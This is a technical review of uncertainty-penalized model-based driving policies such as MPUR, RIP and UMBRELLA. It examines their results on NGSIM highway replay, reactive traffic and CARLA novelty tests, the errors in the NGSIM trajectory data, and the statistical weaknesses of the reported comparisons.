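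Canziani explained that without the penalty, the policy learned actions for which the model predicted an entirely black picture. A black picture has no cars in its green channel and no lane markings in its red channel, so both costs are zero. No recorded drive ends in a black picture, and the masked copies of the network varied widely in their predictions of what comes next.

The uncertainty figure of 0.4 is less trustworthy than the 1081.2 because MPUR's training pushed it down. Training without the penalty did not push U in either direction, so 1081.2 is good evidence that the policy had left the region covered by the model's training data.

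Assuming the table reports U after normalization, the 0.4 suggests that the model's estimated uncertainty was about the same for MPUR's imagined driving as for ordinary recorded driving. If the uncertainty of recorded driving followed a bell curve, its average after normalization and the cut-off would be 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Real uncertainties are unlikely to follow a bell curve exactly, so the close match is probably a coincidence, but the order of magnitude should be right.

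A car that really did leave the highway might also see a picture with no cars or lane markings near it, and its true cost under this formula would be low. Canziani's lecture describes the unpenalized cars as either colliding or moving off the road. Some of the low predicted costs could therefore have been correct, and the problem would then be that the cost function didn't count leaving the road as a cost. The published training script adds an off-road cost, which would fix this. Comparing predicted and actual costs along the same drives would show how much each problem contributed, but the paper reports only the predicted ones. The lack of an off-road cost can't explain the collisions, because a car about to hit another has a high true proximity cost.

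Henaff and colleagues also trained a separate network to estimate the two costs from predicted states. U measures disagreement about the next state, so it might not reveal an error in that network.

### Is uncertainty the essential ingredient?

Henaff and colleagues conclude that the penalty is essential, and relative to value gradients it clearly is. Their own second method complicates this. MPER, for model-predictive policy with expert regularization, also trains a policy by backpropagation through the world model, but it needs no uncertainty estimate. It minimizes the distance between the predicted states and the states that the recorded car actually went through:

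Σᵢ₌₁..T ‖ŝₜ₊ᵢ − sₜ₊ᵢ‖.

With the deterministic model, MPER succeeded on 63.7% of drives, compared with 69.1% for MPUR. So any objective that keeps the policy near the recordings for many steps at a time can produce most of the improvement over value gradients. The uncertainty penalty added another 5.4 percentage points, or 11.1 when comparing the best version of each method.

MPER copies the recorded drivers, so it depends on their driving well. MPUR only needs the recordings to cover the relevant situations, because it uses the task cost to choose among the behaviors they contain. This comparison doesn't capture that practical advantage. Testing it would require recordings with a lot of bad driving, and the I-80 data contain no collisions among the test cars.

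The same information leak probably explains why MPER falls to 4.6% with random z. To match a particular recorded future, MPER has to infer z from that future. If z already contains the turn, the prediction matches the recording whatever the policy does, so the policy learns very little.

### Rollout length and the choice of z

Longer rollouts greatly improved both MPUR and MPER. Henaff and colleagues attribute this to the policy having to stay near the training data for longer. An action may lead only slightly away from familiar states at the next step but far from them later, and a short rollout ends too soon to include the larger departure.

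Long rollouts helped here even though a model's errors can accumulate over them. The uncertainty penalty may be part of the reason, since it steers rollouts away from where the errors are large. But MPER benefited too, so the penalty isn't the only possible reason. Lu and colleagues' later search on the simulated hopper also arrived at much longer rollouts.

The source of z during policy training mattered even more than z-dropout did. An appendix gives these success rates:

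| World model | z sampled from the prior (%) | z inferred from the recording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With z-dropout | 72.1 | 30.8 |
| Without z-dropout | 63.6 | 19.2 |

Inferred values of z come from a real drive, so they describe a consistent sequence of turns and can override the policy's steering throughout the rollout. Values sampled from the prior are independent from one step to the next, and Henaff and colleagues suggest that this makes their unwanted effects on the steering partly cancel out.

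All four policies in that table had the uncertainty penalty, so the penalty does not protect a policy from a model that responds wrongly to its actions. The masked copies of the network can all wrongly predict that steering has little effect, and U stays low because their predictions match.

The benefit of z-dropout is less certain. In the main results, it raises MPUR's success rate from 71.8% to 74.8%, and the reported ranges overlap. In the appendix, it raises the rate by 8.5 points, from 63.6%. The two scores without z-dropout differ by 8.2 points, so differences between experiments are large enough to account for much of the apparent gain. The main results use the best rollout length for each method, which might explain the discrepancy.

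### How closely the test resembled driving

Three seeds are enough to establish a difference between 0% and 69%, but not a difference of three percentage points. The seeds also varied only the policy training. Henaff and colleagues don't report retraining the world model, and another model trained on the same data would have different errors for a policy to exploit. Choosing the best rollout length for each method also inflates the scores somewhat, unless the choice was based on different cars from those in the final test.

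They also tested only one positive penalty weight, comparing λ = 0.5 with λ = 0, so the experiment doesn't establish whether 0.1 would have left some exploitation or 5 would have made the cars too cautious. The team's code repository, *pytorch-PPUU*, includes a policy with a stated success rate of 82.0%. The repository gives no seeds or test details, and the released script includes cost terms that aren't in the paper, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

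The experiment measured task success better than it measured collisions or off-distribution excursions. The success rate counts both collisions and leaving the road as failures, so the separate effect on collisions is unknown. The only measure of off-distribution excursions is U itself, although the team had the data to compute an independent one.

The policy also had a much easier view of the road than a real car has. Its input was a clean drawing made from camera footage taken 30 stories up, with every nearby vehicle in its correct place, including those that a truck would hide from a driver. A real car has to detect lanes and vehicles with its own sensors, and detection errors would be another source of unfamiliar inputs. In the test environment, the policy's actions also changed the car's speed and direction directly, and the tires could not lose their grip.

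The training and test cars used the same 500 meters of road on the same afternoon. Many test cars probably drove beside training cars and appear as green rectangles in the training cars' pictures. The unfamiliar states in this experiment therefore come from a policy driving oddly on a familiar road. The results provide no evidence about a new junction, snow, or a different style of driving.

The human score is 100% because none of the recorded test trajectories contains a collision, and replaying them among the same recorded cars reproduces the same traffic, so it doesn't measure human skill. Diehl and colleagues point out that, because the other cars don't react, the most likely way to score 100% is to drive exactly as the recorded human did. A policy that safely brakes a little earlier than that driver can be hit from behind by a car that would have slowed down in real traffic.

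Some of MPUR's failures may therefore be caused by the test, and other researchers have replaced replay for this reason. *MPCFormer* (2025) uses the traffic simulator Vissim, in which other vehicles react, and calibrates it to within 3% of the NGSIM recordings in average speed and number of lane changes. Measuring crash rates in reactive traffic requires this kind of test, because the 2019 experiment cannot distinguish a collision that the policy caused from one that a human driver behind it would have avoided.

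## Retesting highway policies against replayed and reacting traffic

Two later studies tested MPUR on the same Interstate 80 recordings. The first kept log replay and found a success rate close to the original. In the second, learned policies drove the other cars, and MPUR's failure rate fell from 25.2% to below 10%. Much of the failure rate measured in 2019 therefore seems to come from the replayed traffic.

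### A cautious planner in traffic that can't see it

UMBRELLA, a 2021 method by Diehl and colleagues, plans online. For each candidate sequence of actions, an ensemble of learned models predicts several futures, each with different behavior from the other drivers. The planner searches for the sequence with the best predicted reward. A second version, UMBRELLA-P, scores each sequence by its worst predicted outcome, so how cautiously it plans doesn't depend on a penalty weight.

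In Diehl and colleagues' log-replay test, MPUR succeeded in 70% of drives, UMBRELLA in 60% and UMBRELLA-P in 53%. The MPUR result is reassuringly close to the 74.8% reported by a different team, Henaff and colleagues. The ranking is less certain because the test may have been small. Diehl and colleagues don't state the number of drives, but all their rates are consistent with 30, which would mean 21, 18 and 16 successes. With so few drives, a gap of five successes could easily be due to chance.

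If the ranking is real, the most cautious method did worst. Diehl and colleagues explain that UMBRELLA-P tends to stay in its lane, where replayed cars that don't react to it hit it from behind. If the planner drives 2 m/s slower than the human driver it replaced, in case the car ahead brakes, after five seconds it is 10 m behind that driver's recorded position. The next car still follows its recorded path, so if it was 10 m behind the human driver at that moment, it hits the planner's car.

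Log replay can lower the score of any method that makes a car slow down, including an uncertainty penalty. But UMBRELLA-P also guards against aleatoric uncertainty about what other drivers might do, which MPUR's penalty is designed to exclude. UMBRELLA-P's low score is therefore weak evidence about penalizing epistemic uncertainty.

### When the reward prefers the worse driver

Diehl and colleagues also compared the methods by reward. The recorded humans scored 1.463. MPUR, MBOP (an earlier ensemble planner) and both versions of UMBRELLA scored higher, mainly because they did better on the lane-keeping part of the reward. Simple imitation was the only learned method to score lower than the humans, at 1.185. Despite its higher reward, MPUR failed in three out of ten drives, while the humans completed every one.

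The cost function of Henaff and colleagues shows how this can happen. Overlapping a lane marking costs up to 0.2 per step, so a lane change that takes five seconds, or 50 steps, can cost up to 10. A collision adds a proximity cost of at most 1 at the moment of impact and ends the drive, so no more costs follow. A human who changes lanes safely can therefore have a higher total cost than a policy that stays in its lane and crashes.

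An uncertainty penalty can't fix this. A designer would have to weight collisions much more heavily, or measure success directly and choose the cost weights accordingly.

### Letting the other cars react

Sobal, Canziani and colleagues (2022), in *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving*, tested four methods, each in log replay and in two kinds of reactive traffic, where learned policies drive the other cars. Canziani and LeCun worked on both this study and the original. In one kind of reactive traffic, the original MPUR policy drives all the other cars. In the second, they are driven by an improved policy that uses an exact *kinematic model*, a set of equations for the test car's own movement.

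The table gives the percentage of drives that failed. Sobal and colleagues call these crash rates but also episode failure rates, so they probably include drives in which the car left the road.

| Method | Log replay | Reactive, improved policy drives others | Reactive, original policy drives others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy (MPUR) | 25.2 ± 3.0 | 9.5 ± 1.0 | 5.7 ± 2.6 |
| Policy with kinematic model | 15.1 ± 1.9 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |
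| Online planner, coupled model | 25.4 ± 1.4 | 4.2 ± 1.1 | 3.3 ± 0.9 |
| Online planner, separate models | 13.2 ± 1.2 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.6 |

The replay figure for MPUR appears to be carried over from 2019, since it is exactly 100 minus that year's 74.8% success rate, with the same spread of 3.0. The reactive figures are new, but an appendix gives slightly different ones for the same policy, 7.3% and 4.8%, without explanation. Across both sets of figures, reactive traffic reduced MPUR's failures by 62% to 81%.

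Log replay also distorts the comparison between methods. The coupled planner and the original policy fail equally often in replay, but in reactive traffic the planner fails roughly half as often as the policy. The planner with separate models has the lowest failure rate in replay but comes second to the improved policy in reactive traffic. Sobal and colleagues expected replay to favor this planner because it assumes that other cars ignore the test car, as replayed cars do.

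The reactive figures could be too low, though. The policies driving the other cars were trained to keep their distance and stay in lane, which may make them more accommodating than human drivers. If the test car cuts in too closely, they will make room for it. MPUR's failure rate among human drivers is probably between the replay and reactive figures, but neither test shows where.

Even the best reactive result falls far short of human driving. Its 1.0% failure rate amounts to about one failure every 20 km, if each drive covers the 209 m that Henaff and colleagues reported for human drivers.

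### Errors in the recorded traffic

Replayed cars don't react, and some of their recorded movements never happened. Traffic researchers found serious errors in the NGSIM data soon after the Federal Highway Administration promoted it in 2006 as detailed and accurate. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) was an early warning about noise in the speeds and accelerations.

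Punzo (2014), in *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns*, reported that 13% of accelerations in the raw data from the first of the three I-80 recording periods were above 3 m/s², and another 7% were braking harder than 5 m/s². About 7% of the minimum gaps between a vehicle and the one ahead were negative, meaning the two vehicles overlapped. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which introduced an alternative set of drone recordings, also lists false collisions among the faults of the raw NGSIM data.

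These overlaps are hard to reconcile with the perfect score that Henaff and colleagues reported for human drivers. If 7% of their roughly 560 test cars overlapped another vehicle, about 39 human drives should have counted as collisions. Their processing may have removed the overlaps, or their collision check may have missed them, in which case it may also have missed some of the policy's collisions.

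Many of the errors come from the way the original researchers combined the video:

- They projected each camera's view onto a flat map of the road, which misplaces anything above the ground. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) found that the tracking often followed the upper parts of trucks and buses for this reason. It also found a vehicle that took on another's identity after changing lanes.
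- Positions drift. Coifman and Li (2022), in *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories*, compared one truck's recorded path with the video over 80 m of road and found errors of up to 7.3 m.
- The seven camera views overlap slightly where they should meet exactly. Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, showed that this causes systematic speed and acceleration errors at all six boundaries.
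- Some vehicles were hidden from the cameras, and the researchers filled in their positions by interpolation, as *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) notes.

A pixel in the projected video covers about 0.15 m of road, so an overlap of even three pixels moves a car forward by an extra 0.45 m. If the jump happens within one frame, it adds 4.5 m/s to the car's apparent speed. Smoothing spreads the jump over more frames, but the car still ends up in the wrong place relative to cars that haven't crossed the boundary yet.

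Researchers disagree about whether cleaning can repair the NGSIM data. Montanino and Punzo (2013), in *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory*, proposed a procedure that removes impossible accelerations and reconstructs the missing pieces while keeping each trajectory consistent. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, concluded that no cleaning of the published positions would be enough. They later re-extracted the trajectories by hand from the video of the first period, which added 23% more vehicles and followed them over a 14% longer distance. Testing MPUR on these trajectories would help show how many of its replay failures come from tracking errors.

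The data are still usable for some purposes despite the errors. When Punzo calibrated driver models on raw and on corrected trajectories, the simulated congestion differed less than he expected from errors that large. Collisions are more sensitive to the errors because they depend on the gap between two vehicles, whereas congestion is averaged over many. If an error makes a recorded truck suddenly move 5 m, it can turn a safe gap into a crash.

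An uncertainty penalty probably offers little protection against such errors. If cars in the training data regularly jump forward, a world model can learn this behavior, and its masked copies will make similar predictions. In MPUR's model, the random input z can represent the jumps as if drivers had chosen them, so U stays low.

Tracking errors also complicate the comparison between replayed and reactive traffic. Cars driven by a policy follow its accelerations and steering, so they don't jump between cameras as the recorded cars do. Switching to reactive traffic therefore both removed the jumps and let the cars respond. Sobal and colleagues' figures don't show how much each change mattered, although the lack of any reaction probably has the larger effect in dense traffic.

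### An exact model of the car's own movement

The kinematic model seems to have improved MPUR substantially. In the 2019 design, one network had to learn both how traffic behaves and how the car responds to its own controls. Sobal and colleagues instead calculate the car's response with the kinematic model. Every tenth of a second, it updates the car's position from its speed and direction, its speed from its acceleration, and its direction from the steering command. The learned model receives the resulting position and velocity and predicts the next picture of the road.

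The calculation needs no training data, so training can't exploit errors in it. It also makes the model less likely to ignore the steering, which was a major weakness of the original. But the calculation is exact only because the simulated car obeys the same equations, which a real car on a wet road does not.

The improved policy also has a new term in its task cost, for leaving the road. Sobal and colleagues point out that without it, driving off the highway costs no more than crossing a lane marking. They tested the original policy with this term added, which helps to separate the two changes:

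| Policy | Log replay | Reactive, improved policy drives others | Reactive, original policy drives others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (appendix figures) | 25.2 ± 3.0 | 7.3 ± 2.1 | 4.8 ± 2.3 |
| With off-road cost | 25.4 ± 1.6 | 2.1 ± 0.8 | 3.3 ± 0.2 |
| With off-road cost and kinematic model | 15.1 ± 1.9 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |

In log replay, the off-road cost made no difference, so the kinematic model probably produced the whole improvement. In reactive traffic, the off-road cost accounted for 5.2 of the 6.3 percentage points gained when the improved policy drove the other cars, and for 1.5 of the 3.7 points gained when the original policy drove them.

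This suggests that many of MPUR's failures in reactive traffic came from driving off the road. The uncertainty penalty should have discouraged this, because cars in the recordings stay on the highway. Either the world model's uncertainty estimates were too low beyond the edge of the road, or the penalty was too weak to keep the car on the road. A simple term in the task cost worked better and needs no uncertainty estimate.

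### The cost of computing the penalty online

Sobal and colleagues' coupled planner uses the same kind of world model as the improved policy but searches for actions while driving. It starts with a plan of no acceleration or steering for the next two seconds and adjusts it in 11 rounds of gradient descent. It omits the uncertainty penalty because computing it made each round impractically slow.

The planner was already far too slow for a real car:

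| Method | Computing time per step (ms) | Relative to the 100 ms available |
|---|---|---|
| Either learned policy | 1.2 | 0.012 |
| Online planner, separate models | 509.5 | 5.1 |
| Online planner, coupled model | 1,162.6 | 11.6 |

A plan covers 20 steps, so 11 rounds require 220 predictions from the world model for every action the car takes. With the ten dropout masks from the released MPUR training script, the penalty would require another 2,200. If the computer made these predictions one after another, each action would take roughly 13 seconds. A graphics processor can run the masks in parallel, so the increase in time should be smaller. Diehl and colleagues' ensemble planner did not run in real time either.

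MPUR avoids the problem by paying for the penalty during training, so the finished policy needs only 1.2 ms per step.

The coupled planner, which has no uncertainty penalty, failed in 25.4% of replay drives, compared with 15.1% for the improved MPUR policy. The policy presumably kept the penalty, since Sobal and colleagues based its cost function on the original. The two also weight the task costs differently and choose actions differently. The policy learned from 70,000 training updates, while the planner has 11 rounds to improve each plan and may stop at a poor one. Any of these differences could explain the gap in failure rates.

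The planner with separate models had the lowest failure rate in log replay, although its published cost function contains no uncertainty term. This makes it even harder to credit the penalty for low failure rates. The planner first predicts the traffic for the next three seconds as if the test car held its speed and direction. It then keeps that prediction fixed while it searches for the best actions, and calculates the car's own movement from the kinematic equations.

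This design makes the traffic model much harder to exploit, because the planner's actions never enter it. The unpenalized policies of 2019 found strange actions for which the world model predicted an empty road. This planner can still steer into a gap that the model has wrongly predicted, but it can't create the gap by steering oddly. The drawback is that it can't anticipate how other drivers will respond to it, for example by making room when it signals to merge. Its cost function also differs in several ways, including a small reward for progress, and Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which change gave it an advantage over the coupled planner.

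Sobal and colleagues also tested all four methods in a scenario where the car drives between two others and the one in front brakes suddenly. Only the planner with separate models avoided a crash. A penalty could make a policy less likely to brake very hard if hard braking is rare in the recordings. But the coupled planner had no penalty and also crashed, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that trained policies tend to respond too smoothly for emergencies.

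Neither study ran the same policy with and without the penalty in reactive traffic. The 2019 comparison comes from log replay alone. Some of the difference would probably remain in reactive traffic, because the unpenalized policies covered only about 15 m on average before they failed. Other drivers would have had very little time to avoid them, and couldn't have stopped them from driving off the road. How much the penalty reduces collisions when other drivers have time to react is still unknown.

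## City driving simulators with deliberately unfamiliar situations

In the highway tests, cars reached unfamiliar states mainly through their own odd driving, so a cautious policy could avoid those states by driving much as the recorded humans did. Experimenters can also choose the unfamiliar situation themselves, for example by training a car in a town without roundabouts and then testing it at a roundabout. Every route through the roundabout leads into states that the training data don't cover, so a cautious planner can only favor the plans that the car's models disagree about least.

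Penalizing uncertainty still seems to help in unfamiliar situations. In a 2020 study, cautious planners completed about 70% of unfamiliar drives, compared with 53% for a planner that relied on a single model. A later test on a left turn was too small to be conclusive. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use uncertainty to decide when to ask for help, or train on hazards instead of avoiding unfamiliar states, so their results are weak evidence about the penalty.

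Most of these tests use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with several artificial towns. Other cars in CARLA can respond to the tested car, which avoids the main problem with log replay.

### How robust imitative planning scores a plan

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced robust imitative planning (RIP), which uses an ensemble of networks trained to imitate an expert driver. Given the scene x and a possible path y for the next few seconds, network k outputs qₖ(y | x), the likelihood that the expert would take that path. The network computes this likelihood one position at a time, using a normal distribution that depends on the scene and the earlier positions.

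The planner starts with a rough path and adjusts it by gradient ascent to maximize

combineₖ [log qₖ(y | x)] + log p(G | y).

The second term is higher for paths that end near the goal G. A conventional controller then converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking.

The versions of RIP differ only in how they combine the networks' scores. The worst-case version uses the lowest score for each path, and the averaged version uses the mean. Filos and colleagues also tested an optimistic version, which uses the highest score, and DIM (deep imitative model), an earlier method with only one network.

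The following scores are invented, and all three paths end equally close to the goal:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | −9 | 3 | −1 | −9 |
| B | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| C | −12 | 4 | −13 | 4 | −7 | −13 |

The optimistic planner chooses C, which is likely under only one network. The averaged planner chooses A because its likelihood under two networks is high enough to outweigh its low likelihood under the third. The worst-case planner chooses B, which is not especially likely under any network but not very unlikely under any either.

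Both cautious versions penalize disagreement between networks, though neither has an explicit penalty weight. With two networks, the lower score equals the mean minus half the gap between the scores, so the worst-case rule acts like an uncertainty penalty with a fixed weight. The averaged version has a similar effect because it averages the logarithms of the likelihoods. If one network assigns a path a likelihood near zero, the logarithm is a large negative number that greatly lowers the mean. When the log scores are normally distributed across the networks, their mean is lower than the logarithm of the average likelihood by exactly half their variance.

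RIP penalizes disagreement about what an expert would do, rather than about what happens next, as MPUR does. RIP's networks never predict how traffic will respond to an action, so they aren't a world model. Even at an empty roundabout, the networks can disagree about which way an expert would go round. If they all agree that an expert would pull out in front of an approaching van, RIP adds no penalty for uncertainty about whether the van will brake.

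The planner can still exploit errors in these networks, so RIP tests whether ensemble disagreement protects a planner in unfamiliar places, but it provides only indirect evidence about penalties on a world model.

### The CARNOVEL tests

Filos and colleagues built a set of tests called CARNOVEL. They trained every method on demonstrations by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one town, Town01, then tested it on 27 routes in four groups: sharp or otherwise abnormal turns, a busy town, hills and roundabouts. Each route had ten drives from randomized starting conditions. A drive succeeded only if the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

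A new town may not present a new kind of situation. According to Filos and colleagues, two of the earlier methods in their comparison had scored almost 100% when trained in Town01 and tested in Town02. In the roundabouts, no earlier method succeeded on more than 20% of drives.

The table gives success rates in percent. The last column combines the four groups, weighted by their number of drives.

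| Method | Abnormal turns (70 drives) | Busy town (110) | Hills (40) | Roundabouts (50) | All (270) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation | 65.7 | 5.5 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 32 |
| Learning by cheating | 0.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 | 17 |
| Learning by cheating, exact positions | 2.9 | 65.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 28 |
| DIM (one network) | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 53 |
| RIP, optimistic | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 51 |
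| RIP, averaged | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 70 |
| RIP, worst case | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 69 |

The fairest comparisons are among the last four rows, because these methods use the same kind of network and planner. Both cautious versions beat DIM in every group, by about 17 percentage points overall. The optimistic version did no better than DIM even though it had a full ensemble, so the benefit depends on how the planner uses the extra networks.

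The optimistic version isn't a neutral control, however, because it favors paths that one network overrates. It could therefore perform worse than an ensemble planner that ignores disagreement. Averaging also cancels some of the networks' random errors, which would help even if disagreement carried no information about danger. Testing a version that averages the likelihoods without first taking logarithms would help separate these effects.

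The worst-case version is more pessimistic, but its overall success rate was almost the same. It did better in turns and roundabouts, and worse in the busy town and on hills. The 17-point gain over DIM is weaker evidence than 270 drives would suggest, because the ten drives on each route probably tend to succeed or fail together. A gain that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance in 270 independent drives, but the evidence here is closer to that from 27. The gain appeared in all four groups, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

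Despite its caution, the worst-case planner failed on 58% of roundabout drives. In the busy town, the "cheating" method, which had access to the simulator's exact positions but used no ensemble, slightly outperformed both cautious planners, so accurate perception may matter as much as caution in traffic.

### Infractions per kilometre

Filos and colleagues also counted infractions, meaning accidents and violations of traffic rules, for each kilometre driven:

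| Method | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM (one network) | 5.56 | 8.47 | 6.87 | 6.19 |
| RIP, optimistic | 7.93 | 3.74 | 5.49 | 6.78 |
| RIP, averaged | 7.86 | 5.86 | 0.26 | 5.48 |
| RIP, worst case | 4.91 | 3.17 | 1.83 | 4.32 |

(The paper's tables label these figures as thousandths, but its text treats them as plain counts, which fits the failure rates much better.)

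The worst-case planner had fewer infractions than DIM in all four groups. The averaged planner had more than DIM in the abnormal turns, despite succeeding more often there. That difference may be noise, because the reported errors on the two infraction rates are ±5.70 and ±4.06. Even the worst-case planner had 4.91 infractions per kilometer, or about one every 200 meters.

Infractions per kilometre can also make a poor driver look good. "Learning by cheating" had 1.61 infractions per kilometre on the hills, fewer than the worst-case planner, but it succeeded on half of its drives, compared with 87.5% for the planner. It averaged 541 metres per drive there, and a long drive that ends with one infraction has a low rate per kilometre. The success rates are probably the better guide to the value of caution.

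### Familiar maneuvers in unfamiliar places

Filos and colleagues also tried a planner that chose among 64 typical paths taken from the autopilot's driving. It ran about 20 times faster than the gradient search and did just as well in familiar scenes, but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones.

This is probably because a town without roundabouts contains few paths that suit a roundabout. An uncertainty penalty could cause the same problem if it kept a car to familiar maneuvers in a place that required new ones. RIP is less restrictive because its gradient search can reach a new path if the networks score it reasonably well.

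### Predictions on recorded drives

RIP's advantage on recorded data was smaller. Filos and colleagues used nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, and measured how far each method's predicted path ended from where the vehicle actually went. The average final error, in meters, was:

| Method | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| DIM (one network) | 8.22 | 8.91 |
| RIP, optimistic | 7.92 | 8.39 |
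| RIP, averaged | 7.62 | 8.19 |
| RIP, worst case | 7.45 | 8.09 |

The worst-case version reduced the error by about 9% in each city. But the optimistic version achieved 39% of that improvement in Boston and 63% in Singapore, so a large part of the gain came from having several networks. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control how the benchmark split its training and test scenes, and so couldn't ensure that the test scenes were unfamiliar. They also didn't use the predictions to drive a car, so the results provide no evidence about collisions.

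### Asking an expert when unsure

Ensemble disagreement can also trigger a car's request for help. To test whether it gives enough warning, Filos and colleagues collected, for each method, 50 scenes that ended in a crash and measured the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. RIP's disagreement was a useful warning sign, but the likelihood from DIM's single network was not.

AdaRIP, an adaptive version of RIP, requests a path from an expert when the variance of the chosen path's log scores exceeds a threshold. The car then follows the expert's path and retrains its networks on it. The threshold is set on separate data to limit the proportion of dangerous scenes it would miss. In the experiment, CARLA's autopilot acted as the expert, and success on the hardest tasks rose as it supplied more demonstrations.

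This improvement comes from new training data as well as caution, so it isn't further evidence for the penalty. It also depends on an expert who is always ready. A human passenger would have to notice the request, understand the situation and take over, perhaps within the same four seconds. Filos and colleagues warn that AdaRIP may need many demonstrations and can forget what it learned earlier.

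### A left turn with too few trials

UMBRELLA, the online planner from the highway retest, uses a world model of traffic. Diehl and colleagues also tested it on an unprotected left turn at a busy intersection in CARLA's Town04, with six other cars approaching from three directions. The cars started in the same range of positions as in training for half of the tests, and in changed configurations for the other half to create unfamiliar situations.

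Each condition had 30 scenarios, so the reported success rates correspond to these counts:

| Planner | Familiar starts | Unfamiliar starts |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELLA | 19 of 30 (63%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| UMBRELLA-P (worst case) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| MBOP (predicts one future per action) | 8 of 30 (27%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| One-step imitation | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Diehl and colleagues suggest that pessimism somewhat reduces success in familiar situations and seems to help in unfamiliar ones. This is plausible because the worst-case planner acts as if other drivers will refuse to give way, so it waits longer and should have fewer collisions. Its successful turns in the unfamiliar scenarios took an average of 13.55 seconds, compared with 13.10 for the standard planner.

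But 16 successes against 13 is very weak evidence. If the two planners were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 61% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The reversal between the two conditions could also easily be luck, since equally good planners would produce a swing this large about one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting a true ten-percentage-point difference at the 5% significance level would require roughly 390 scenarios per planner. If both planners faced the same scenarios, comparing their results on each one might require fewer.

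The evidence that predicting several futures helps is stronger. In the familiar scenarios, UMBRELLA succeeded 19 times and MBOP 8 times, a gap that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. This improvement comes from modeling aleatoric uncertainty, which an epistemic penalty is designed to exclude.

UMBRELLA-P's worst-case rule is also a crude test of epistemic caution. The ensemble had only two models, and UMBRELLA-P planned with whichever predicted the lower total reward over all its sampled futures. RIP's worst-case rule instead scores each path with the network that rates it lowest, so a path needs a reasonable score from every network. UMBRELLA-P can therefore choose a plan because of an error in the selected model's traffic predictions, even if the other model predicts a crash.

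The training data may have limited every planner in this test. Diehl and colleagues generated 1,200 training drives with imperfect drivers, including one that waited at the intersection for a random time and then turned without watching for cross traffic. They then removed the drives that ended in collisions, which left dangerous turns that happened to end well but no crashes. A reward model trained on these recordings would have had no examples of the collision penalty. They noticed that some of the recorded drivers' aggression carried over into the planners' behavior.

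To succeed in this test, a planner also had to finish within a time limit. The published rates count both collisions and timeouts as failures, so they don't show whether the pessimistic planner crashed less often or waited too long in different cases.

### Retraining after the situation changes

A car that will spend a long time in a new situation can learn from it as well as be careful. *AdaWM* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies a driving agent that has a pretrained world model and policy and must adapt to a new task in CARLA. The agent maximizes a return that combines predicted rewards with an estimate of later rewards and has no uncertainty term.

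In one example, an agent that had learned to turn right at a four-way intersection had to turn left, and its performance dropped sharply at first. Wang and colleagues tried retraining only the world model, only the policy, or the two alternately, and the agent recovered fastest when they retrained only the world model. As long as the world model mispredicted the approaching traffic, changes to the policy were based on bad predictions.

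AdaWM tries to identify which part is the bigger problem. Its mathematical analysis bounds the loss in performance by one set of terms for errors in the world model and another for the policy's unsuitability to the new task. At each step, AdaWM estimates both mismatches and updates the model if

D(P, P̂) > C · D(π, π̂),

and otherwise updates the policy. Here D is the total variation distance, P and P̂ describe how the old and new situations evolve, π is the current policy, π̂ is the best policy for the new task, and C is a constant. Wang and colleagues report better success rates and times to collision than competing methods.

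A large uncertainty penalty might only have discouraged the car from turning left. AdaWM can instead correct the model, but only after the car has collected data by driving in the new situation. Any mistakes the car makes while collecting that data are harmless in a simulator.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) uses an expert to reduce such mistakes. A car learns by trial and error at CARLA intersections without traffic lights. During training, it follows the expert's advice for a short period when either its epistemic or its aleatoric uncertainty is high. This improved success by 5–7% over the same learning algorithm without advice.

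The trigger responds to both kinds of uncertainty, so this overall gain can't be credited to epistemic uncertainty alone. The car also requests help only when its uncertainty exceeds a set percentile of recent values. This relative threshold makes sense early in training, when uncertainty is high in nearly every situation, but a long stretch in a completely unfamiliar town would raise the threshold until high uncertainty counted as normal.

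### Handing control to a rule-based driver

A system can also respond to uncertainty by relying more on simple rules. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking*, did this on a simulated four-lane highway. Their planner draws candidate actions from a learned policy, its own previous plan and a rule-based driver. It simulates the candidates in a world model, discards those whose predicted safety cost exceeds a budget, and keeps the best remaining one. Liu and colleagues trained a small network, the router, to set how many candidates come from each source and to favor the rule-based driver when uncertainty is high.

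The uncertainty they call epistemic is actually the spread of the planner's best candidates, which is a poor substitute for ensemble disagreement. The spread can be large even with a perfect world model, for example when overtaking a truck and staying behind it are both good options. It is small when the model is confidently wrong and the best-scoring candidates all follow the same bad plan.

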